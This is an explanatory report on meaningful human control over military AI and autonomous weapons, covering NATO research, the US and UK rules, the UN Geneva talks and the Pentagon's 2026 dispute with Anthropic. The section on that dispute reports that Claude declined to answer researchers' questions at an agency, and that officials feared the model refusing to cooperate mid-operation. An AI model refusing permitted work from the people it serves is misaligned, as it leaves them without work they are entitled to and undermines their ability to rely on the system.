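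Allies with different ideas of "appropriate" may also work together through Maven. Its director, Colonel Arnel David, told AFCEA's conference that his team was connecting a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", in which one country's sensor can find a target for another country's weapon. If the country with the sensor assumes that an officer will study the image before firing, and the country with the weapon assumes that somebody already has, the weapon may be fired without anyone studying the image closely.

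Maven's users also build their own applications on it. David counted just under 50 when he spoke in 2026 and expected hundreds of builders by the end of the year. The reliability principle requires each application to have an explicit use case and to be tested within it. The task force then had eight members, for a system with more than 10,000 users, and planned to double in size. Someone else at NATO may be checking the new applications, but neither the task force's interviews nor the announcements explain who checks them or whether an application that fails can still go into use.

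## NATO's research on meaningful human control

NATO's published policy does not define how much human involvement is "appropriate", but researchers in the alliance's Science and Technology Organization (STO) have worked on the question since at least 2019. The STO is a forum where member and partner countries use their own resources to carry out joint research. Its Human Factors and Medicine Panel (HFM) first ran a small exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, and then a larger research group, HFM-330, which worked for about four years.

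The group's findings do not bind any ally. Its members came from defence laboratories, universities, NASA and a private company, and one was from Australia, which is not in NATO. Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence ministry's laboratory and draw on the group's research, also warn readers not to treat their paper as British policy. A report on cognitive warfare by NATO's chief scientist carries a similar notice that it does not represent the official position of the alliance or of any government.

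### The working description

HFM-330 wrote a working description of control as a common starting point for its research. Under this description, people have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" in order to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not want, immediately or in the future.

Under this description, a person can have control without approving every shot, because "influence" is weaker than "decide". The description also requires only the ability to influence, so an officer who could have stopped an attack, and had the time and information to do so, was in control even if she did nothing.

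The exploratory team's research had produced a more ambitious version, in which control enables "the best possible operational outcomes". Boardman and another colleague, Butcher, wanted both meaningful control, which helps people obey law and ethics, and effective control, which helps them fight well. HFM-330 was right to drop the phrase about the best outcomes, because a crew can control its weapons fully and still lose the battle. But the newer wording does not mention law or ethics either. A commander who wants an unlawful effect and gets it would satisfy the description, just as she would satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory.

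### Six dimensions and a swarm of small boats

The exploratory team divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. In *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, the Dutch researcher van Diggelen (2019) presented a scenario that suits these dimensions well. A warship's crew notices small boats approaching. Some are fast and probably attack craft, while others are probably fishing boats. A helicopter and what is probably a drone are also in the air. Van Diggelen wrote that the situation is hard because the attackers are unpredictable and manipulative, time is short, the choices are ethically difficult, and the crew has too much information to take in.

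Suppose twelve boats are four nautical miles from a ship and approaching at 40 knots. They will arrive in six minutes, which gives the ship's weapons officer 30 seconds for each. His software tracks the boats, labels them and proposes targets for the guns.

Freedom of choice is the degree to which the operator can choose from all the available courses of action. He could radio a boat, fire a warning shot, send the helicopter to look, ask the captain to turn away, or attack. A screen that offers only "engage" and "ignore" steers him away from most of these options before he has considered them.

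The operator's ability to influence the system's behaviour depends on what the software lets him change. He might forbid the guns to fire towards the harbour before the attack begins, or take boat 7 off the target list during it. A system can offer many options and still give him little influence, for instance if it has already assigned a gun to boat 7 and does not apply his change until the gun has fired.

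He also needs enough time to take in the information, decide, and have his decision take effect. If a gun needs five seconds to respond to a command, he has 25 seconds for each boat instead of 30.

Understanding the situation means knowing enough about the world outside the ship to make an informed choice. Attackers may hide among the fishing boats or pretend to be fishermen. A clear camera image of the people on the boats would be much more useful than twelve identical red dots on a map.

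Understanding the system means knowing what state it is in, where its information came from, how good that information is and why it recommends what it does. The label "hostile" might come from a camera image of a machine gun or from the boat's speed alone. The officer would understand the situation but not the system if he saw that boat 7 was a fishing boat but didn't notice that the guns were in automatic mode.

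Finally, the officer has to be able to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances. When the shooting starts, frightened fishermen may flee at full speed, some of them towards the ship. An officer who knows exactly what the software is doing now may not know whether it will then relabel them as attackers.

The same ship can score very differently depending on how the navy arranges its defence. The ratings below are illustrative.

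| Dimension | The officer approves each shot | The captain sets limits an hour ahead, and the guns then fire by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Low, if he can only approve or reject | High, since she can still avoid the area |
| Influence on behaviour | High, because no gun fires without him | High beforehand, none once the attack starts |
| Time | Low, with 30 seconds for each boat | High |
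| Understanding of the situation | Fairly high, with live images | Low, because she has only a forecast |
| Understanding of the system | Depends on the screen and his training | Depends on the briefing and her training |
| Ability to predict | Helpful | Essential, because she cannot correct the guns later |

A ship's designers cannot simply add up such ratings. If the officer has only two seconds for each boat, excellent images and a perfect understanding of the software will not save the fishermen. Improving one dimension can also worsen another, since every extra camera image or explanation takes time to read. Boardman and McNeish set no minimum for any dimension and give no rule for combining them.

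HFM-330 showed how a navy could turn the dimensions into requirements for a supplier. In one of the group's examples, a system must provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the system, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The square brackets mark a placeholder, which each project has to replace with something measurable, such as 20 seconds for each boat. Until then, the sentence does not meet the researchers' own definition, under which a requirement must be unambiguous and testable. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests to include some form of user testing, in live or simulated conditions. One of the group's examples also requires suitable training environments, where the officer could practise against swarms that include fishing boats.

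### Control over a system's whole life

By the time the officer looks at boat 7, other people have made many of the decisions that determine how much control he has. Engineers chose the software's training images, and if these included no wooden fishing boats, the labels will be unreliable. The navy decided how many people would work in the operations room. Someone wrote the rules of engagement, and an instructor decided whether the crew's exercises would include frightened fishermen or only obvious attackers.

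HFM-330 therefore divides the work of keeping control into stages: design, testing, training and mission planning, the mission itself, and a debrief. Law, policy and organisational culture influence every stage. The order can vary, because an army may have to redesign and retest a system in the field when the enemy or the surroundings change. Boardman and McNeish also cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello's argument that control over design is more stringent than control during use. An engineer who builds in a limit does not have to assume that the operator watching the system will understand it well enough to step in.

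Verdiesen and colleagues proposed a framework with two axes, which Boardman and McNeish call perhaps the most comprehensive in the literature. One axis is time: before, during and after deployment. The other has three layers. Governance covers law and policy, the socio-technical layer covers people and their organisations, and the technical layer covers the machine. Applied to the ship's guns, it might look like this:

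| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Lawyers review whether the weapon is legal | A legal adviser helps the captain apply the rules of engagement | Officials assess whether the policy worked |
| Socio-technical | The crew trains with the system | Officers follow set procedures and record who is responsible for what | Investigators analyse incidents, and the crew reports failures |
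| Technical | Engineers test the software and check its training data | Engineers limit its behaviour for the mission and watch for surprises | Engineers retrain it with the recorded data |

The table helps a navy find gaps, such as training crews thoroughly but never reviewing the boats that its software mislabelled. But a navy can have something in every cell and still give the officer only two seconds to decide. Spreading control over many people also makes it easier for each to assume that someone else is responsible. Boardman and McNeish recognise this danger and want organisations to record who is accountable for the system's effects and give staff a way to report a loss of control.

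Boardman and McNeish name two important problems that need more research. The first is that several systems can each be well controlled but still be out of control when they operate together. Suppose one ship's warning shots make fishing boats turn towards a second ship, whose software treats the sudden turn as an attack. Neither crew controls the combined effect, although each controls its own guns. The second problem is how to reassess control quickly during an operation, since a fishing fleet might leave harbour at dawn and make the previous night's settings dangerous.

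### When people can only decide beforehand

With sixty boats instead of twelve, the officer would have six seconds for each and could not judge them one by one. Prior control may then be the only feasible kind. The same applies when nobody can supervise in real time, for example because an enemy has cut the radio link.

Prior control can start with a decision that involves no software, such as keeping the guns switched off near a fishing port. If the captain allows automatic fire, she can limit it to an hour, a stretch of open sea and boats above a certain speed. HFM-330's example requirements include information about the likely future situation in which the system will act without supervision. To set her limits, the captain needs to know when the fishing fleet goes out, which she can't learn from a live picture of an empty sea.

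Boardman and McNeish add that prior control is meaningful only if people have accounted for possible moral, ethical and legal complications in advance. For example, the captain must consider what the guns should do if a fast boat is carrying refugees, or if an attacker has stopped and raised his hands. Writing a rule does not deal with a case the software cannot recognise, so she has to choose limits that make that case very unlikely, or keep a person involved.

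*Meaningful Human Command* (2023), a book chapter, proposes recording such decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients decide how doctors should treat them if they become unable to choose. The officers responsible for a weapon would likewise deliberate while they had time, and the record would later help show who had decided what. Unlike patients, who accept risks for themselves, a captain who writes a directive also puts fishermen at risk without their consent. Officers may also not foresee what happens, so a directive needs a safe default for unexpected cases.

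Sometimes the navy itself causes the lack of time. If a navy buys fifty armed drone boats and trains two people to supervise them, those two people will be unable to supervise the boats in real time. Its planners can then claim that only prior control is feasible, and on the day of the attack they will be right. But the navy could have trained more people or bought fewer boats, which is a good reason to consider control when it signs the contract.

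### The final report and its 17 methods

NATO STO published HFM-330's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, in December 2025, and NATO announced it on 14 January 2026. The introduction classifies control by when people exercise it (real-time or prior), who exercises it (single or distributed) and what they act on (direct or indirect). An officer who stops a gun has real-time, single and direct control, while officials who draft rules of engagement together have prior, distributed and indirect control. People who insist on "human control" without specifying which kind may be asking for very different things.

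The introduction also distinguishes older planning and search algorithms from deep learning, generative AI and AI distributed over several systems. This distinction matters especially for predicting what a system will do. An engineer can often follow an older planning program step by step to see why it assigned a gun to boat 7, but it is much harder to see why a deep-learning program gave the boat a particular label from a camera image.

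The researchers present 17 potential methods for keeping control. According to Nordic Defence Sector, these range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations, and the researchers stress that there is no universal solution. They recommend human-centred design, which involves the people affected early. For the ship, this would mean that weapons officers try a rough version of the screen before the navy orders the final one.

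The methods depend on each other. A test of situational awareness might show that officers lose track when there are more than eight boats. The test alone does not improve anyone's control, but the navy could respond by redesigning the screen, adding a second officer or limiting where the ship may use automatic fire. The researchers hope that their methods will lead to further research into practical solutions, so the 17 methods are better understood as candidates than as proven safeguards.

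To show how the methods interact, the group uses a "holistic bow-tie model", a map shaped like a bow tie. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) presented such a map earlier, and six of its ten authors were members of HFM-330. The map starts with a small system, such as the officer and his screen, and links it to larger ones: several ships working together, the navy, society and the global environment. It also connects control with related ideas such as ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the map in the final report extends to Earth and space.

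A warship that gets its position from satellites depends on space. If the enemy jams the satellite signal, the software may wrongly place boat 7 inside or outside the permitted zone, and the officer may not notice. The map can also reveal a mismatch between authority, accountability and the ability to intervene, which people often treat as one idea. An officer may have the authority to stop the guns and be accountable for what they hit, but be unable to stop them because his screen responds too slowly. He is then in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The map does not show how much control is enough for a navy.

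The final report also discusses how meaningful human control relates to NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, in a section of no more than two pages. Boardman and McNeish use Verdiesen's framework and put NATO's principles in its governance layer, before deployment. The principles then set expectations that engineers, instructors and commanders have to meet. The working description overlaps most with governability, since a person who can prevent an undesired effect can also avoid an unintended consequence. But it also specifies that the person needs sufficient time, which the published principles do not. An ally could therefore use the six dimensions to give "appropriate human-machine interaction" a testable meaning, although nothing obliges it to.

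### Control over information

Researchers have also applied the term "meaningful human control" to systems that don't fire weapons. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare* summarises a symposium, HFM-377, with 180 participants from 28 countries. They discussed how AI affects the information that armies and the public rely on, and wanted to separate exaggerated fears, such as "killer robots", from the problems caused by the speed and complexity of modern war. These concerns overlap somewhat, because speed is one of the main reasons armies might let weapons choose targets by themselves.

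Information warfare can weaken human control of a weapon without touching its software. Before the swarm arrives, an enemy might flood social media with faked videos of fishermen loading rockets. The weapons officer would still have his screen, his six minutes and a working stop button, but he would start with false information about the situation. The participants concluded that researchers need robust ways to evaluate human control and should test AI systems repeatedly in the environments where people will use them. They also worried that human factors might again be the first thing sacrificed for speed.

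### "Meaningful human command"

Some military researchers think "control" is the wrong goal. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. They say this would hold back the military advantages of AI as robots become more capable and each person works with more of them. They propose that people should command such machines much as officers command soldiers.

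Hepworth and colleagues take mission command, which has its roots in the Prussian army, as their model. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risk she accepts, and her subordinates decide how to achieve it. For example, a captain with twenty armed drone boats might order them to keep attackers two miles away and spare fishermen, without directing each boat. NATO has adopted mission command as its overarching philosophy. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability as well as making decisions and leading. Control is the narrower authority over part of what subordinates do.

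This objection works well against the strictest ideas of control, such as Article 36's demand for a positive human step to start each attack. It works less well against HFM-330, whose description requires only timely and informed influence and whose report allows for prior, distributed and indirect control. The captain could meet that standard by setting the drone boats' limits beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues list setting constraints and monitoring progress among the functions of mission command, and HFM-330 includes both in its stages of planning and carrying out a mission, so the two sides disagree on these points mostly about terminology.

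They differ more on trust. Mission command works because a lieutenant understands what the captain wants, including things she never said. He knows that "keep attackers away" does not permit him to ram a rescue boat, and he can be court-martialed if he does. Software may follow the words of an order but miss its purpose, and nobody can hold it accountable. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Until a machine can show that it understands an order, the captain has to rely on tests and on her ability to predict what it will do, one of the exploratory team's six dimensions.

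The objection is strongest when one person controls many systems. The six dimensions mostly describe what a person can know and do about "the system", as if there were only one. A captain with twenty drone boats might follow the state of each, but with 500 she could only judge the fleet as a whole. HFM-330 can reply that control may be distributed among many people, but Boardman and McNeish concede that combinations of systems need much more research.

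Command alone could also be a very low standard. A captain who sends out the drone boats with a lawful order, but can neither call them back nor predict what they will attack, is still in command of them. This might satisfy EDIP's requirement of a responsible chain of command, but it would no longer meet HFM-330's description as soon as the boats did something she wanted to prevent.

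## United States and United Kingdom rules on human judgement in weapon systems

NATO lets each ally decide how much human involvement a weapon needs. The United States has a directive with definitions, tests and a formal review. The United Kingdom has a broader policy and an internal rulebook for all military AI.

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds the department's own staff. Its main rule requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

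### Judgement without approval of each attack

The rule does not require a person to approve each attack. The department can approve autonomous weapon systems, which by definition attack without further human action once activated. A commander may exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what. Before development starts, senior officials must check that the design allows for human judgement in the weapon's expected "planning and employment processes", which implies that judgement before the final shot also counts. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government likewise argued that human judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon.

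An army could therefore meet the rule with one well-informed decision at launch, even if nobody could call the weapon back. This is close to the standard in Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 primer because Paul Scharre had led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. The rule falls short of Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks. Like NATO, the department does not define "appropriate".

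### Who selects the target

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count, because an operator who names only a model leaves the weapon to select which tanks to attack. The weapon's software may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target.

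If the officer who has four seconds to judge a truck approves the strike and a missile then homes in on it, the missile would probably count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The directive sets no minimum time or information for a selection, so this would probably be true even if she had no real control over the choice. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review. A developer who adds an approval button therefore has an easier route to fielding a weapon than one who acknowledges that the weapon chooses its own targets, even if the button makes little difference.

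The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover the program that recommended the truck. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring programs such as Maven closer to the directive's tests and reviews. The difficulty is deciding what else would count, since a map or a weather forecast also influences which targets an officer selects.

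### Tests and screens

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic tests, whether or not they need senior review. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get more operator input. For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms using new data, which would help if an enemy began to disguise its rocket launchers as farm trucks.

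The directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction, so a developer cannot treat a mistaken click as solely the operator's problem. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive does not quantify those levels, but it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

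The directive's requirements for the screen and controls are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to readily tell which actions are theirs and which are the system's, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. In the terms used by NATO's researchers, these requirements mostly help operators understand the system. They help less with understanding the situation, since a screen could show the weapon's status perfectly without showing the civilians beside the target. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, the directive does not mention automation bias, but it does require the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in how to exercise appropriate judgement.

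### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs the unanimous approval of three officials before formal development and again before it enters operational use. For development, they are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. For operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

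At the first review, officials look at the design, the test plans, the risks to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. By the second, the developers must have demonstrated that the weapon's capabilities, screens, procedures and training allow people to exercise appropriate judgement. This is a better safeguard than a promise in a design document, because a realistic demonstration could reveal that a weapons officer who understands a screen in a quiet office fails to do so with twelve boats approaching. The working group that supports the reviewers consists only of government employees and serving military personnel, so no outsider has to see the results.

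| Weapon | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | No |
| Supervised system that protects a crewed ship or a staffed base by intercepting sudden or massed attacks | No, if it engages only materiel |
| Supervised system that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles | No, if it engages only materiel |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No, if it targets only materiel |
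| Weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode | Yes, unless another exemption covers it |
| Approved weapon with substantially different software, targets or surroundings | Yes, again |

"Materiel" means, roughly, equipment. The defensive exemptions cover missile-defence systems for ships and bases, but not an automatic gun that guards a base against intruders, because its targets are people. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt system in a way that falls outside its exemption, such as aiming a ship's missile-defence system at a town.

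In cases of urgent military need, any of the approving officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes only this review, so the weapon must still allow for human judgement and be tested. But tests in an emergency are probably short, and under a waiver the senior officials no longer check whether the testing was adequate.

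### How much difference the directive makes

The 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15 in the original, and its additions include a flowchart and the working group (Breaking Defense, 2023). Breaking Defense reported that the revision turned a vague review into a usable procedure but imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the result an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, and cited a 2019 finding that no system was known to have gone through senior review. The review may have discouraged developers from proposing such weapons, or nearly everything they built may have been exempt. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the department can keep individual reviews secret.

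In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. It asked about six "responsible AI" tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo, not about Directive 3000.09. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

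Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because officials approving an autonomous weapon that needs senior review must verify that a monitoring regime is in place before anyone uses the weapon. They can hardly do so if the project's own staff do not know whether there is one.

### The order to update the directive

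On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No public report seems to confirm that the department issued the update, although it may have done so unannounced. Until it publishes a replacement, the 2023 text remains the best guide to its rules.

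The memorandum requires the update to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and does not repeat the phrase about human judgement. It calls for "controllable" systems and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon could meet that definition if an operator corrected its settings after a mistaken strike. The 2023 directive is stronger because it requires human judgement over the use of force itself. The update could keep that wording, since nothing in the memorandum conflicts with it.

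In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favoured updating the Pentagon's definitions over completely rewriting them, while CSIS wanted to extend them to targeting software. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI deciding what to hit. He added that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

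The armed forces had already changed part of their targeting doctrine in April. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the revised doctrine describes present systems as ones in which a human initiates actions. The doctrine foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would shift the human from in the loop to on the loop. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The practice the official described is stricter than the directive requires, so the department could abandon that practice without breaking its own rule.

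### What Congress has added

Congress has mostly imposed reporting requirements. An act of December 2023 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, and one of December 2024 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a further provision, apparently from the defence authorisation act for 2026, requiring the defence secretary to give notice of waivers. If the department complies, members of Congress can at least find out how often it has waived a review for "urgent military need". None of these provisions sets a minimum level of human judgement.

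The next US defence act may do more to promote the adoption of autonomous weapons than to control them. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a similar command. A specialised command might test autonomous weapons better than the existing services, but it would also be responsible for getting them into use, which would give it a reason to judge its own tests leniently. The House of Representatives had not agreed to the proposal, and Democrats, who won both chambers in November, take over the committees in January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes.

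### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its technology. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic asked for contract terms that would bar the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so Anthropic's condition on weapons would have ruled out a use that the department's own policy allows.

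After talks failed, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's contracts on 3 March by designating the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was unlawfully retaliating against it. The administration defended its actions as national security measures.

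In August a federal judge in California held that one of the two laws did not permit the designation and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as not requiring a supplier to have bad intentions. The dissenting judge thought it did.

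The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The majority found that the department reasonably feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

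Both sides could present their position as a defence of human control. A commander cannot rely on a tool that may refuse her orders, and she answers to an elected government in a way that a company does not. But a developer may know better than the buyer where its model fails, and a contract term lets it prevent uses it thinks the model is unfit for. A contract term also differs from a refusal in the middle of a battle, because Anthropic could have forbidden the use of Claude in autonomous weapons without training Claude to refuse anything. The department would still have had to trust the company's interpretation of the term.

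The June memorandum supports the government's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. With limited exceptions, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policy. A Pentagon spokesperson has since told MeriTalk, in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, that the department no longer uses Anthropic's products. The California ruling still blocks the broader restrictions, and by mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington decision. In May the department signed agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

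### British policy

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in June 2022, the British Ministry of Defence opposed creating and using weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. Article 36 had earlier used the word "meaningful" in criticising the ministry. "Context-appropriate" gives commanders much the same freedom as the American "appropriate". "Involvement" is looser than "control", because a person can be involved in a decision that she has no power to change.

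The ministry accepted that people could be involved either by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. Article 36's old objection applies to the second form, since somebody always sets some limits. The ministry can reply that loose limits would not be meaningful, but it did not say how tight they must be. It also has no official definition of an autonomous weapon system. A House of Lords committee recommended one in December 2023, but the government declined to adopt it. Without a definition, a developer cannot escape scrutiny by relabelling a weapon, but the UK also lacks a clear point, like the one in the American directive, at which a special review must start.

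In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a mandatory rulebook for its staff on "dependable" AI. It covers all of the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons. Responsible AI Senior Officers answer for how their parts of the ministry put the policy into practice, and project teams must consider ethical risks throughout a system's life. The US directive applies only to weapons and requires three senior Pentagon officials to review the most sensitive ones. JSP 936 could therefore cover a targeting program that the United States does not count as a weapon.

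### One loitering munition under both sets of rules

A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose an officer launches one to search a ten-kilometre-long valley for 40 minutes and attack the first vehicle it recognises as a mobile rocket launcher. She has chosen the type of vehicle, the place and the time, but not the individual launcher.

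Under the American directive, the munition is an autonomous weapon because a type of vehicle is not a specific target group. No exemption applies, because the munition is lethal and does not defend a ship or a base. If she had instead picked out three particular launchers on live video, it might count as semi-autonomous, provided her tactics made it likely that its sensor would see only those three. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can cross the valley in 15 minutes, so the longer the munition circles, the less likely its sensor is to see only the chosen three. The directive does not specify how long it can circle before it stops counting as semi-autonomous.

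The British column below applies the wording of the 2022 policy to the same munition.

| | American directive | British policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Two senior approvals, unless there is a waiver. Legal review, realistic tests and trained operators. The officer uses the munition as approved. | People set limits that suit the valley and are tight enough to be meaningful |
| During flight | The munition stays within the intended time and area, and otherwise breaks off or gets operator input. Nobody has to watch. | Real-time supervision if the context calls for it |
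| Afterwards | The service monitors whether changes in the system or its surroundings require new tests | People remain involved, for example by reviewing the strike and correcting the software |

Suppose a family in a farm truck drives into the valley half an hour after launch. An American munition without a radio link could still comply with the directive if the reviewers had accepted how its design and planned use dealt with risks to non-targets. The British policy does not clearly require a link either. But if civilians often use the road, and the officer had a munition she could have watched and recalled, it would be hard to call her choice of one without a link context-appropriate.

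If the munition hit the truck, an American investigator could start by checking the records to see whether the three officials had approved this munition for this type of target and these surroundings, or whether the deputy secretary had waived their review. If neither had happened, there would be a breach even if the officer had been careful. A British investigator would have to judge whether 40 minutes was too long for that valley, and the officer could answer that there was no rule against it.

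## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years. If states ever agree on how long a loitering munition may search an area by itself, they will probably do so in Geneva.

### The Convention and its expert group

The Convention dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A binding rule on autonomous weapons would be another protocol.

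The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a director of the organization accuses some states of "weaponizing" this rule to prevent progress. The rule also keeps the countries that build the weapons in the talks, and armies are more likely to follow a protocol their own governments accepted.

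The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, and in 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the US military academy at West Point, says their core is that humanitarian law applies in full and that people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying it to machines. The principles also call for a responsible chain of human command and control. They accept that people and machines may interact in different ways at different stages of a weapon's life, so an officer could meet them either by deciding everything before launch or by approving every shot.

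In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of a possible agreement that might or might not be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it repeatedly over the next two and a half years. The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

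### Which weapons the text covers

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch explained that neither what the weapon was designed for nor its main function matters, according to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition. A drone sold as remote-controlled would still fit the description if it also had a mode in which it finds and attacks targets alone.

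A weapon falls outside the description if it attacks a "specific group of targets" that people chose. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction, so the munition sent to attack the first rocket launcher it recognises in a valley is autonomous under both.

### "Control and human judgment"

The December version of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgment". The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that states argued over the new word order in the group's final week.

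Israel welcomed the change. It had objected to "human judgment and control" because readers might think it meant that a person must control the weapon the whole time it operates. The United Kingdom also agreed with the new order, but on the grounds that states control weapons by many means besides a person at a screen, including the way they govern their forces.

Norway had already considered the older phrase a major concession and was sceptical of reversing it. Pakistan pointed out that "human" now describes only the judgement, so a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise asked the group to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control". The chair's draft partly addressed this by adding that human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly", but Nigeria then worried that "indirectly" might permit nominal human involvement.

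The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that an attack will comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan objected that a commander could make this determination in good faith before launch and then have nothing more to do, whether or not she could restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel disliked the same words because they seemed to require a human determination for every use.

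Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore called this impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. Norway replied that, under the proposal, a person must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, but need not have constant control.

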